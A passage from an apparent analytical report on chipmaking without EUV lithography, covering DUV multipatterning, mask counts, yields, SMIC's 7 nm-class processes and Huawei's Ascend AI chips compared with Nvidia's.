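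| 72 GPUs on fast links instead of eight | Up to 4.4 times | Group size yes, link speed unmeasured |
| Denser and faster transistors, 7 nm to N3P | 2.8 to 3.0 times | No |

Circuits for smaller number formats take up less space on any process. In Dally's figures for 45 nm, an 8-bit integer multiplier is about a sixth the size of a 16-bit floating-point one. A 7 nm chip could therefore do what Rubin does and fit many more 4-bit circuits than 16-bit ones.

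Memory performance should also carry over fairly well to an older process. *Defying Moore* notes that chipmakers have built the circuits that connect to HBM on processes as old as 16 nm. According to Patel, many AI chips connect to memory along the left and right edges of the die and to other chips along the top and bottom. A 7 nm die has the same edge length as a 3 nm die of the same size, so it has as much room for these connections. It is less clear how fast 7 nm circuits could drive each connection, or how much power they would need at Rubin's speeds.

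The memory built into the die would hold about a fifth less data in the same area, because an SRAM cell on N7 is 29% larger than on N5 or N3E. The chip would therefore have to fetch data from HBM more often, but this effect is small next to the threefold difference in arithmetic.

Patel did not say which of Rubin's features would be impossible on 7 nm. He did tell Sequoia that DeepSeek shaped the experts in its V3 model for Hopper and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chip. Developers could do the same for a new 7 nm chip if there were enough of those chips to justify the work. Tests with models designed for Rubin would then underestimate how much useful work the 7 nm chips could do.

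## Replacing EUV layers with DUV multipatterning

A chipmaker short of EUV exposures can still use a process denser than 7 nm by printing some of its EUV layers with DUV scanners instead. On a 5 nm process, replacing one EUV exposure takes roughly three to five DUV exposures, plus the deposition and etching between them. DUV can print lines as close together as those on TSMC's N5, but cutting those lines in the right places and aligning the extra masks is harder.

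### How DUV prints patterns finer than its limit

In practice, one pass through a DUV immersion scanner can print lines at pitches down to about 76 nm, according to a contributor to SemiWiki's forum. That is slightly above the theoretical limit of 72 nm.

The simplest way to print finer lines is to repeat the cycle of lithography and etching. The factory prints every other line and etches those lines into the layer below. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, and it halves the pitch to about 38 nm. The weakness is that the second set of lines can be misaligned with the first. If the second set lands 2 nm too far left, each of its lines has a gap 2 nm too narrow on the left and 2 nm too wide on the right.

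Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) halves the pitch of the printed lines with a single exposure. The scanner prints temporary lines, called cores, at twice the final pitch. The factory covers the cores with a thin film and etches straight down, leaving film only on their sides. It then removes the cores, and two thin walls called spacers remain in place of each one. The spacers' positions depend on the core's width and the film's thickness.

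Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats this process, using the first spacers as the new cores. This halves the pitch again, still with only one exposure. However, if the cores are slightly too wide or the film is slightly too thick, the gaps between lines are uneven. This error, called pitch walking, can reduce a chip's speed and power efficiency, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*.

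Spacers form long parallel lines, but the wires on a chip have to start and stop. The factory therefore needs cut masks, which remove pieces of the lines, or block masks, which prevent etching where a wire should end, and each mask requires another exposure.

| Technique | Exposures for the lines | Exposures for cuts | Smallest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DUV immersion exposure | 1 | Usually none | About 76 nm |
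| Litho-etch, twice | 2 | Sometimes | About 38 nm |
| SADP | 1 | 1 or more | About 38 nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 2 to 4 | 19 to 20 nm |
| One standard EUV exposure | 1 | Sometimes | 26 nm rated, 30 to 32 nm in practice |

*Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 20 nm for SAQP. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* (chentfred) gives 19 nm, which is a quarter of the single-exposure limit.

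### One metal layer from exposure to finished wires

In 2017 the Belgian research institute imec described how to make a metal layer with a pitch of 32 nm, close to what N5 needs:

1. An immersion scanner prints core lines at a pitch of 128 nm.
2. The factory deposits a film, etches it back to spacers and removes the cores. The pitch is now 64 nm.
3. It repeats the deposition, etch and removal. The pitch is now 32 nm.
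4. It etches these lines into a layer of silicon nitride, which sits on a layer of titanium nitride.
5. It coats the wafer with carbon and resist and prints the blocks, small pillars that stand wherever a wire should end.
6. It etches the combined pattern into the titanium nitride, which then serves as a stencil for etching trenches into the insulator below.
7. It fills the trenches with metal.

The blocks in step 5 are too dense for one DUV exposure, so the all-DUV version splits them across three masks. The layer takes four DUV exposures, one for the lines and three for the blocks. A single EUV exposure could in principle print the whole layer directly.

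imec tested a hybrid, with DUV for the lines and one EUV exposure for the blocks. It expected the hybrid, with EUV for the vias too, to cost 20% less than the all-DUV version, and direct EUV printing to save a further 3%. Under a cap, though, the hybrid saves nothing on this layer, because direct printing also takes one EUV exposure. It would help only on layers that need two or more.

The same arithmetic shows whether DUV can reach a given pitch. N5's tightest metal has a pitch of 28 nm, so the core lines need a pitch of 112 nm and are 56 nm wide. By the Rayleigh criterion,

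k1 = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39

This is well above the physical limit of 0.25. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the same figure and concludes that DUV could make this layer, though at a higher cost than EUV. For N3E's 23 nm metal, k1 would be about 0.32, which is still possible, so the lines alone don't rule out DUV even at 3 nm.

### How many DUV exposures replace one EUV exposure

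In *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, written in 2018 before any chipmaker used EUV in volume production, Scotten Jones estimated how many DUV layers each EUV layer would replace. Jones, whose firm IC Knowledge models chipmaking costs, expected five EUV layers to replace 15 DUV layers on a 7 nm process, or three DUV layers each. These were all contact and via layers. If the process also used EUV for metal layers, nine EUV layers would replace 23 DUV layers, or 2.6 each.

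For 5 nm, he forecast 111 masks without EUV and 70 with it, including 11 or 12 EUV masks. The EUV version would therefore have 58 or 59 DUV masks, 52 or 53 fewer than the all-DUV version. Since each mask takes one exposure, each EUV exposure would replace 4.4 to 4.7 DUV exposures on average.

TSMC's N5 came out close to the forecast. In a 2019 conference paper, TSMC said that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, but its presenter said more than three, according to SemiWiki. TSMC also showed a graph of mask counts without absolute numbers. Jones found that 78 masks for N7 and 70 for N5 fit the graph well. Cadence, which sells chip design software, read the same graph as about 75 masks for N5 with EUV and over 100 without it.

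Smith (2022), in *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail*, reported Intel's mask counts for Intel 4, its first process with EUV, relative to the earlier Intel 7. Intel 4 needs 20% fewer masks than Intel 7, but without EUV it would have needed about 30% more than Intel 7. Dropping EUV would thus multiply the mask count by 1.3 / 0.8, or about 1.63. The corresponding factor from Jones's forecast for 5 nm is 111 / 70, or about 1.59.

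| Process | Masks with EUV | Masks without EUV | DUV exposures per EUV exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, contacts and vias (2018 forecast) | 73 | 83 | 3.0 |
| 5 nm (2018 forecast) | 70 | 111 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| N5 with 14 EUV exposures, Cadence's reading | 75 | About 105 | 3.1 |
| N5 with 14 EUV exposures, Jones's totals | 70 | 111 | 3.9 |
| Intel 4, if Intel 7 needs 80 masks | 64 | 104 | 4.3 |

The last row also uses SemiWiki's estimate of about 12 EUV exposures for Intel 4. TSMC and Intel built only the EUV versions, so every mask count without EUV is an estimate. But the estimates fall within a fairly narrow range, and four for one is a reasonable working rate for a 5 nm process.

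The 2018 forecast was less accurate about how 7 nm would develop. Jones expected N7+ to have nine EUV layers, but it had at most four. The 7 nm version he forecast with EUV only for contacts and vias resembles N6, which has up to five EUV layers.

At tighter pitches, replacing each EUV mask should take fewer DUV masks, because EUV needs several exposures too. In one SemiWiki article's comparison, a metal layer and its vias take 10 DUV masks or six EUV masks, which is about 1.7 DUV masks per EUV mask. Another SemiWiki article argues that a 30 nm metal layer needs at least three masks with either kind of light: one for the lines and two for the cuts. If so, DUV could replace EUV one for one. That ratio doesn't fit what TSMC and Intel reported for their first EUV processes, but it is more plausible for 3 nm, where EUV lines often need separate cuts.

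### What the extra passes cost

In Jones's model, each exposure and the steps around it add about 1.5 days to the time a wafer spends in the factory. At that rate, a 5 nm wafer takes about 105 days with EUV and 167 without. An older presentation hosted by EUV Litho gives about 90 days for a 14 nm process with 66 masks, or 1.4 days per mask, so the model's figure looks reasonable.

With a longer process, a factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have about 55,000 in progress instead of 35,000. Engineers also have to wait two months longer to see whether a change at the start of the process improved the finished chips, so yields improve more slowly.

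Replacing EUV with DUV multipatterning adds process steps, which take up machines and floor space. Intel told SemiWiki that it cut the number of steps by a factor of three to five where one EUV exposure replaced several DUV ones. In Jones's model of a 7 nm factory, costs were similar with and without EUV, but the EUV version needed less cleanroom space, which TSMC was already short of in 2026.

It is less clear whether DUV costs more money. Intel and imec expected EUV to lower the total cost by removing steps. A SemiWiki article argues the opposite. Using industry estimates from 2021, it finds that two rounds of DUV litho-etch cost much less than one EUV exposure, and four rounds cost less than EUV double patterning. By its figures, even four rounds use just under 85% as much energy as one EUV exposure. But the article compares only patterning costs, leaving out lost yield and longer production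 time.

Masks are a smaller cost. According to SemiWiki's account of Jones's talk, an EUV mask cost about six times as much as an immersion mask in 2018, and the industry expected that ratio to fall to between two and three in the long run. At those lower ratios, the 111-mask set would cost about 18% to 35% more than the 70-mask set. The extra cost matters little for a chip that sells in the millions, but more for one with a short production run.

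Placement errors grow because every mask has its own alignment error. SemiAnalysis gives 1.5 nm for one of ASML's best immersion scanners. If a factory aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, the typical error between them is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 nm

With four masks there are six such pairs, and any one of them can spoil the layer. Jones said that a single EUV exposure can reduce errors in edge position by up to 90%. But EUV adds random errors of its own. In imec's test, where one EUV exposure printed all the blocks, these random errors were the main cause of local variation, and the ends of the wires still varied by about 5 nm.

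Most of the difficulty is in the line cuts. A Shanghai group studied a 5 nm process without EUV and found that some layers would need up to six masks (Chen, *CSTIC 2023*). The group considered line cuts the greatest burden because its scheme did not fully align them to the lines. Yang and colleagues simulate a metal layer with small random errors and apply six tests to the result. The three tests that concern cuts check whether a cut leaves metal behind, is too close to another cut, or damages a power line.

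The effect on yield is hard to estimate. To illustrate with invented rates, if each extra mask and its steps spoiled 0.2% of the chips, the 41 extra masks in Jones's 5 nm forecast would spoil about 8%. At 0.5% per mask, they would spoil 19%. Chen points out that TSMC's N7 improved faster than earlier processes although it had more masks. Another contributor to the same discussion replied that TSMC had probably become better at multipatterning, and that with equal skill, more steps still cause more defects. The reply is convincing, but N7 still shows that a long DUV process can yield well.

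Finally, DUV multipatterning restricts how designers can draw a chip. SADP and SAQP produce lines in only one direction, while EUV can print wires that turn corners. Siemens' *SAMP series finishes with SAMP cut mask decomposition techniques* lists further rules for the cuts, including their width, length and spacing. Designers have to follow these rules before they can see where the final cuts will go. Rules that require more space reduce the amount of circuitry that fits on the die.

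### Which layers can move back

A chipmaker with few EUV exposures should first give up those that take the fewest DUV exposures to replace. On a 7 nm process, these are the contacts and vias, at pitches of about 57 to 60 nm. TSMC printed them on N7 with three rounds of DUV litho-etch, according to Jones. TSMC then replaced some of N7's immersion layers with EUV to create N6, and its *2019 Annual Report* says the two processes have compatible design rules. Replacing those EUV layers with DUV should therefore be possible, although a chip that uses N6's extra density could not be made on N7.

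Contacts and vias are closer together at 5 nm. Jones forecast pitches of 45 to 50 nm for contacts and 38 nm for the tightest vias, so three rounds of patterning may not be enough. One of the SemiWiki articles suggests that a single DUV mask, possibly with SADP, could print such vias if the metal trenches already on the wafer confine them in one direction.

Metal layers with pitches between about 38 and 76 nm can use SADP and cuts, while layers with smaller pitches need SAQP. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a phone chip that the Chinese company SMIC made without EUV, and found that 40 nm was at the limit of double patterning for one of its main wiring layers. N5's 35 nm metal would therefore need SAQP. The wide upper layers offer no way to save EUV exposures, because chipmakers already print them with single DUV exposures.

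| Layers | Likely DUV method | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm contacts and vias, 57 to 60 nm | Three rounds of litho-etch | Low: N7 worked this way |
| Metal at 40 nm or more | SADP and cuts | Low to moderate |
| 5 nm contacts and vias, 38 to 50 nm | Three or more rounds, or vias confined by trenches | Moderate |
| Metal at 28 to 35 nm | SAQP and two to four cuts | High |
| Fin cuts at 5 nm | Four or five separate cut masks | High |
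| 3 nm metal at 23 nm | SAQP near its limit, with more cuts | Very high |

The fins in the table are the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. Factories already print them with SAQP, and EUV can replace only the masks that cut them to length. James reports that Intel used three cut masks for the fins of Intel 7 and four for its lowest metal layer. Intel 4 still prints the lines of its lowest metal layer with SAQP, and James thinks Intel probably uses EUV for the cuts. If so, DUV already prints the easier part of the process's hardest layer, and only the cuts would need to move from EUV to DUV.

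### A 5 nm process with half its EUV layers

If TSMC replaced seven of N5's 14 EUV exposures with three to four DUV exposures each, the process would lose seven EUV masks and gain 21 to 28 DUV masks, for a total of 84 to 91 masks. Wafers would take 3 to 4.5 weeks longer to make.

Each wafer would then use half as many EUV exposures. If the chips were as dense, fast and reliable as standard N5 chips, compute per exposure would double. The 7 nm process with five EUV exposures delivered 1.58 to 1.72 times as much compute per exposure as N5, so the modified N5 would beat it if each wafer kept more than 79% to 86% of a standard N5 wafer's compute. To match N3E, it would need to keep only about 57%. The modified process would also produce more compute per wafer than the 7 nm process, so it would need less factory space for the same total.

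Existing N5 chip designs would not carry over unchanged. Jones's 7 nm model includes five contact and via layers. If N5 has about as many, moving seven exposures to DUV would involve at least two metal or cut layers. Jones expected 7 nm customers to need no redesign if TSMC moved only contacts and vias to EUV, but a full redesign if it moved metal layers. The same should apply to moving layers from EUV back to DUV. EUV can print a wire with a bend, but a pattern of straight spacer lines can't include one. TSMC would have to write new rules for where wires may run and end, then redraw the standard cells, the small circuits that designers use as building blocks. Chip companies would then have to lay out their chips again with the new cells, which takes time and money.

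Even contacts and vias could be hard to convert to DUV. To print them in three DUV exposures, the factory has to divide the holes into three groups so that no two holes in a group are too close together. A layout drawn for EUV may contain clusters of four or more holes that can't be divided this way. Some chips might need only small layout fixes, but others would need new layouts. imec's results suggest a possible design rule against placing two vias directly next to each other. Under that rule, its wire ends left enough margin for vias.

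### Scanners needed to free a million EUV exposures

If each modified N5 wafer saves seven EUV exposures, a factory making about 143,000 of these wafers a year would free a million EUV exposures. If four DUV exposures replace each EUV exposure, the factory would need four million more DUV exposures a year.

AnandTech reported in 2020 that the latest DUV scanners could process up to 275 wafers an hour. With 90% uptime, that is

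275 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.2 million exposures a year

The last column below assumes half the rated speed, to allow for slower running in production.

| DUV exposures per EUV exposure | Extra DUV exposures | Scanners at rated speed | Scanners at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 million | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 million | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5 million | 2.3 | 4.6 |

At Patel's estimate of 75 wafers an hour, a million EUV exposures occupy 1.7 scanners for a year. Freeing one EUV scanner would therefore take about 2.2 immersion scanners running at half their rated speed, again assuming four immersion exposures replace each EUV exposure. If both types ran at their rated speeds, which is 220 wafers an hour for ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner, it would take 3.2 immersion scanners.

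These numbers are small compared with ASML's output. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 279 DUV and 48 EUV scanners that year. But the DUV total includes older types that can't print such fine patterns, and immersion scanners are in short supply too. In January 2026, ASML said limited immersion supply was one of the pressures on its profit margin, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October, it planned to expand immersion capacity for 2028 by more than the 30% it had intended, as CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) reports.

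Freeing 10% of the world's EUV capacity would be a much larger task. With 250 to 300 EUV scanners installed, 10% of capacity is about 16 million exposures a year, and replacing them would take about 65 million DUV exposures. The industry would need 30 to 60 more immersion scanners, unless existing ones had time to spare. It would also need the accompanying deposition, etching and inspection machines, and cleanroom space for it all.

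## What China has made without EUV

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have had none to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, but *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says it won't be commercially viable before 2030. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has still made chips slightly denser than those on TSMC's N6. But its yields are poor, and its main AI customer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of memory probably explains more of that gap than the lack of EUV does.

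### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC's N+2 process first appeared in 2023, in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. It is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7 (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on N+3, the successor to N+2. Ahmad and Wagner took this phone chip apart and measured it against a MediaTek chip made on N6.

| Process | EUV exposures | Gate pitch | Height of a circuit row | Tightest metal pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
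|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0 | 57 nm | 240 nm | About 40 nm | 91 |
| SMIC N+2 | 0 | 63 nm | 252 nm | About 40 nm | About 93 |
| TSMC N6 | Up to 5 | 57 nm | 240 nm | About 40 nm | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 0 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 32.5 nm | 113 |
| TSMC N5 | 14 | 51 nm | 210 nm | 28 nm | 138 |

All the densities use the two-circuit formula that Intel promoted. The figure for N+2 assumes that its circuits span the same number of gate pitches as those on N+3. That assumption would explain why N+2 comes out denser than N7 even though its dimensions are larger.

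N+3 is about 5% denser than N6 and 18% less dense than N5. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, from a competing teardown firm, also found that N+3 is significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. To reach this density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on the lowest metal layer, where N6 needs only double patterning. It also placed the contacts to the transistor gates directly above the transistors, which N6 doesn't do. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest SRAM cell measures 0.026 µm², about the same as N7's and 24% larger than N5's.

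These measurements give a rough idea of what an N+3 wafer could deliver if its yields matched TSMC's. With the standard mix of logic, SRAM and analogue circuits, and N7's density for the analogue part, a whole chip would be about 0.81 times as dense as on N5. If N+3 is also about as fast as N7, then

compute per wafer, relative to N5 ≈ 0.81 × 0.87 ≈ 0.70

That is better than N7's 0.56 to 0.61 and a little under half of N3E's 1.53, with no EUV exposures at all.

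There is some evidence for the assumed speed of N+3. The fastest core of the Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, uses about 4.5 watts, as does the main core of Apple's M1, an N5 chip from 2020. The M1 is 57% faster because its design does 35% more work per clock cycle and its clock speed is 16% higher. The difference in clock speed is close to the 15% speed gain TSMC claims for N5 over N7, which suggests that N+3 is about as fast as N7. But the M1's larger core probably needs more power per cycle, so N+3 may be somewhat slower than that.

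### Yields and costs

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of the largest dies made for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, on SMIC's 7 nm-class N+2 line are usable. The other estimates are for a 5 nm process that SMIC is still developing. *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) gives yields as low as 20% and costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki expected a yield of about 30% and a price 50% higher. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) reports industry claims that wafers could cost up to 50% more and yield a third as many good chips.

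These estimates are so similar that they may come from the same source, and none gives the die size. If wafers did cost 1.5 times as much as TSMC's and yield a third as many good chips, each good chip would cost 4.5 times as much.

The research group Epoch AI gives an example for an immature process, in which a 137 mm² Kirin chip has a yield of 70%. If defects are equally common on a larger die,

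yield = 0.70^(die area in mm² / 137)

An 800 mm² die would then yield only 12%. Huawei's 2025 flagship AI processor, the Ascend 910C, has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each, which would yield 18%. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each, which would yield 35%. A wafer would provide about 14 good 665 mm² dies or 50 good 400 mm² dies. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, which is probably why it chose them.

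SMIC can apparently tolerate these yields. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity and its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. But those figures cover the whole company, including its many older products. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) judged in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that China's advanced logic factories would not be viable without subsidies.

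### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

Huawei's chips also test the estimate that a modern 7 nm design could do 660 to 730 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a full-size die. To make the chips comparable, the table scales each one to 800 mm² of compute die area.

| Chip | Process | Compute dies | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | The same, per 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 1 × 826 mm² | 312 | 300 |
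| Ascend 910C | 7 nm, TSMC and SMIC | 2 × 665 mm² | 750 | 450 |
| Ascend 950 | N+3 | 2 × 400 mm² | About 500 | 500 |
| H100 | N5 class | 1 × 814 mm² | 989 | 970 |
| Blackwell | N5 class | 2 × 800 mm² | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Rubin | N3P | 2 × 800 mm² | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The 910C's rate in the table comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which puts it at 0.76 of an H100's. The Ascend 950's rate is half the 8-bit rate of 1,000 trillion that Epoch AI gives.

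The Ascend 950 does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per unit of area as the A100, so a newer design helps a great deal at 7 nm. But the chip reaches only about 70% to 75% of the estimate, even though N+3 is denser than N7. This suggests that a 7 nm chip can't keep all of Nvidia's design improvements, at least with Huawei's experience and tools.

Per unit of area, Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Rubin is four times as fast. Based on the figures for compute per wafer, the chip process should account for a factor of about 1.6 of Blackwell's lead and 2.4 of Rubin's. Design and power would account for the remaining factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

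The gap per package is wider. At 4 bits, the B300, Nvidia's latest Blackwell chip, does 13,500 trillion operations a second, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion. The Ascend has half as much silicon, which accounts for a factor of two. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to Rubin. It estimates that the B300 does only 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, assuming prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. The two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

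Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package. On its roadmap, performance doubles with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in 2028, a fourfold gain in total. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only about 20% to density, so larger dies, more dies per package and better designs would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.3. Huawei has since moved the Ascend 960DT forward nine months, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*.

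Huawei intends to stack dies vertically in its Ascend chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but not until 2030. It says its first stacked phone chip uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed, partly because signals travel shorter distances. However, both layers use wafer area, and both dies have to work. Stacking therefore makes a package more powerful but does little to increase compute per wafer.

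### Clusters and the Horinger data centre

Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell packages in one rack. According to an analysis on the site Global Neighbours, the Huawei system has almost double the computing power, while Cottier and Bye's ratings imply about 1.6 times as much. But CloudMatrix uses 4.4 times as much compute silicon as the NVL72.

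The system's fast links connect more than the 200 to 215 chips made at 7 nm that would replace a rack of 72 Rubins, which addresses one objection to 7 nm chips. Each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, less than half of Blackwell's 0.9, but it has nearly 50% more bandwidth than Blackwell relative to its computing speed. As in Nvidia's rack, each chip can use its full bandwidth to communicate with any other.

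Huawei can't maintain that in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total. Traffic between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but Epoch AI notes that the company hasn't published the rate between distant chips or between the two halves of the system. Without those figures or independent tests, it's hard to say how much performance the larger cluster loses to communication.

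Software has been a problem too. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

Huawei already has a data centre of about that size in the same region, at Horinger. From satellite images of its cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is probably one of the largest in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to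 match or slightly exceed it.

The site also gives an idea of how much more power the older process needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For Rubin, the SemiAnalysis figures of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt and 6.4 chips per wafer imply about 350,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2.8 kilowatts each. A Rubin is worth four H100s at 16 bits, so it needs about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a third as much as Horinger. The Ascend 950 may not narrow this gap. Epoch AI's projection for the next building, which is due to use that chip, works out at about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, though it rests on assumptions because Huawei hasn't finished the building.

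### Why Huawei makes so few chips

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic and says that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Huawei can't make enough AI chips to satisfy Chinese buyers, so it has shelved its plans to sell them worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

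The supply of logic dies doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, or 720,000 a year. At 50 good dies per wafer, the roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 43,000 wafers, or 6% of that capacity. If SMIC made nothing else, and Huawei had enough memory and lost no chips in packaging, then

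720,000 × 50 / 2 = 18 million Ascend 950s

These would be equivalent to about 9 million H100s, or 40% of Nvidia's output. With a yield of 20% instead of 35%, the share would be about 23%. This is an upper limit, since SMIC also has to make phone chips and processors for other companies. But it suggests that a country without EUV could produce several times as much AI compute as China does now.

China is short of HBM. Of the 1.5 million processors, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed to use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. In 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with the HBM China could make itself.

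Most of Huawei's earlier output is weak evidence of SMIC's abilities. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and used them in most of the roughly 800,000 processors it shipped in 2025. Horinger is therefore largely a product of TSMC's manufacturing and Korean HBM. TSMC's standard 7 nm process uses no EUV, so those dies probably needed no EUV exposures either. The Ascend 950 is a better test of what China can make on its own.

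DUV scanners don't seem to be scarce. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. Each has a theoretical limit of 2.4 million wafer passes a year, for a total of 216 million. SMIC's entire advanced production of 720,000 wafers would need about 58 million passes, at about 80 per wafer, so the scanners bought in 2024 could cover it even at half speed. Only the most advanced immersion scanners are barred to every Chinese buyer. The controls on less advanced ones apply to particular companies, and SemiAnalysis found that tools often reach restricted factories through unrestricted ones nearby. In one case, an overhead track carries wafers between a restricted SMIC building and an unrestricted one.

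China still depends on ASML to maintain its scanners, which need specialised servicing about every six months. CNAS expects that losing this servicing would significantly degrade the fleet within a year. ASML was still providing it in late 2025, so the dependence is more a vulnerability than an explanation for current output. SMIC is also testing an immersion scanner from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) reports that the machine can make 7 nm-class chips with multipatterning. However, new scanners usually take years to become reliable enough for volume production.

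### What TSMC could do with DUV alone

TSMC's N7 and SMIC's N+2 are about equally dense and neither uses EUV, so the lack of EUV can't explain why SMIC's yields are worse. TSMC made N7 well enough for Nvidia to sell the 826 mm² A100, while Huawei has moved down to dies half that size. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues attribute SMIC's yields to immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. TSMC can buy the best immersion scanners and inspection tools and get them serviced without political risk. Its customers have full access to Western design software, which Huawei has had to replace. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard circuits in the Kirin 9030, whereas N6 offers separate dense and fast sets.

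This experience could affect output as much as a new node does. With TSMC's yields, an N+3 wafer would deliver about 0.70 times the compute of an N5 wafer. If N+3 instead had the defect rate in Epoch AI's Kirin example, and N5 had 0.10 defects per cm², the ratio would fall to 0.37 for 400 mm² dies and 0.19 for 800 mm² dies. A forecast for TSMC under an EUV cap should start near 0.70, though the extra patterning steps in N+3 would probably lower TSMC's yield somewhat too.

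SMIC's experience is more informative about density, because TSMC's DUV scanners face the same optical limits. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per mm², the same as N5. SMIC would have to reduce the row height from 228 to 198 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. At least one more metal layer, and perhaps two, would need quadruple patterning. They consider each step plausible but expect all of them together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. Moving power wiring to the back of the wafer might raise density to 164 million in a later process, well short of N3E's 215 million.

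Matching N5's density without EUV therefore looks possible but hasn't been demonstrated, and matching N3E's looks infeasible without stacking. A chipmaker with a few EUV exposures has an easier task. SMIC already sells chips with metal lines printed by DUV at a 32.5 nm pitch, so DUV could realistically replace EUV for N5's 35 nm layer. N5's 28 nm layer would require a finer pitch than SMIC is known to have shipped.

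## Memory, power and redesign time as limits on the gain

A 7 nm process with five EUV exposures delivers 28% to 40% more compute per exposure than N3P, the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin. The gain falls to about 15% to 20% when the EUV exposures for the memory beside the processor are also counted. The 7 nm chips also need more electricity and factory space, and a modern 7 nm design would take years to reach production.

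### Memory's share of the exposures

In Patel's estimate of 2 million exposures for a gigawatt of Rubin systems, logic takes about 1,184,000, including 84,000 for the 5 nm wafers. That leaves 816,000 for 170,000 wafers of DRAM:

816,000 / 170,000 ≈ 4.8 exposures per wafer

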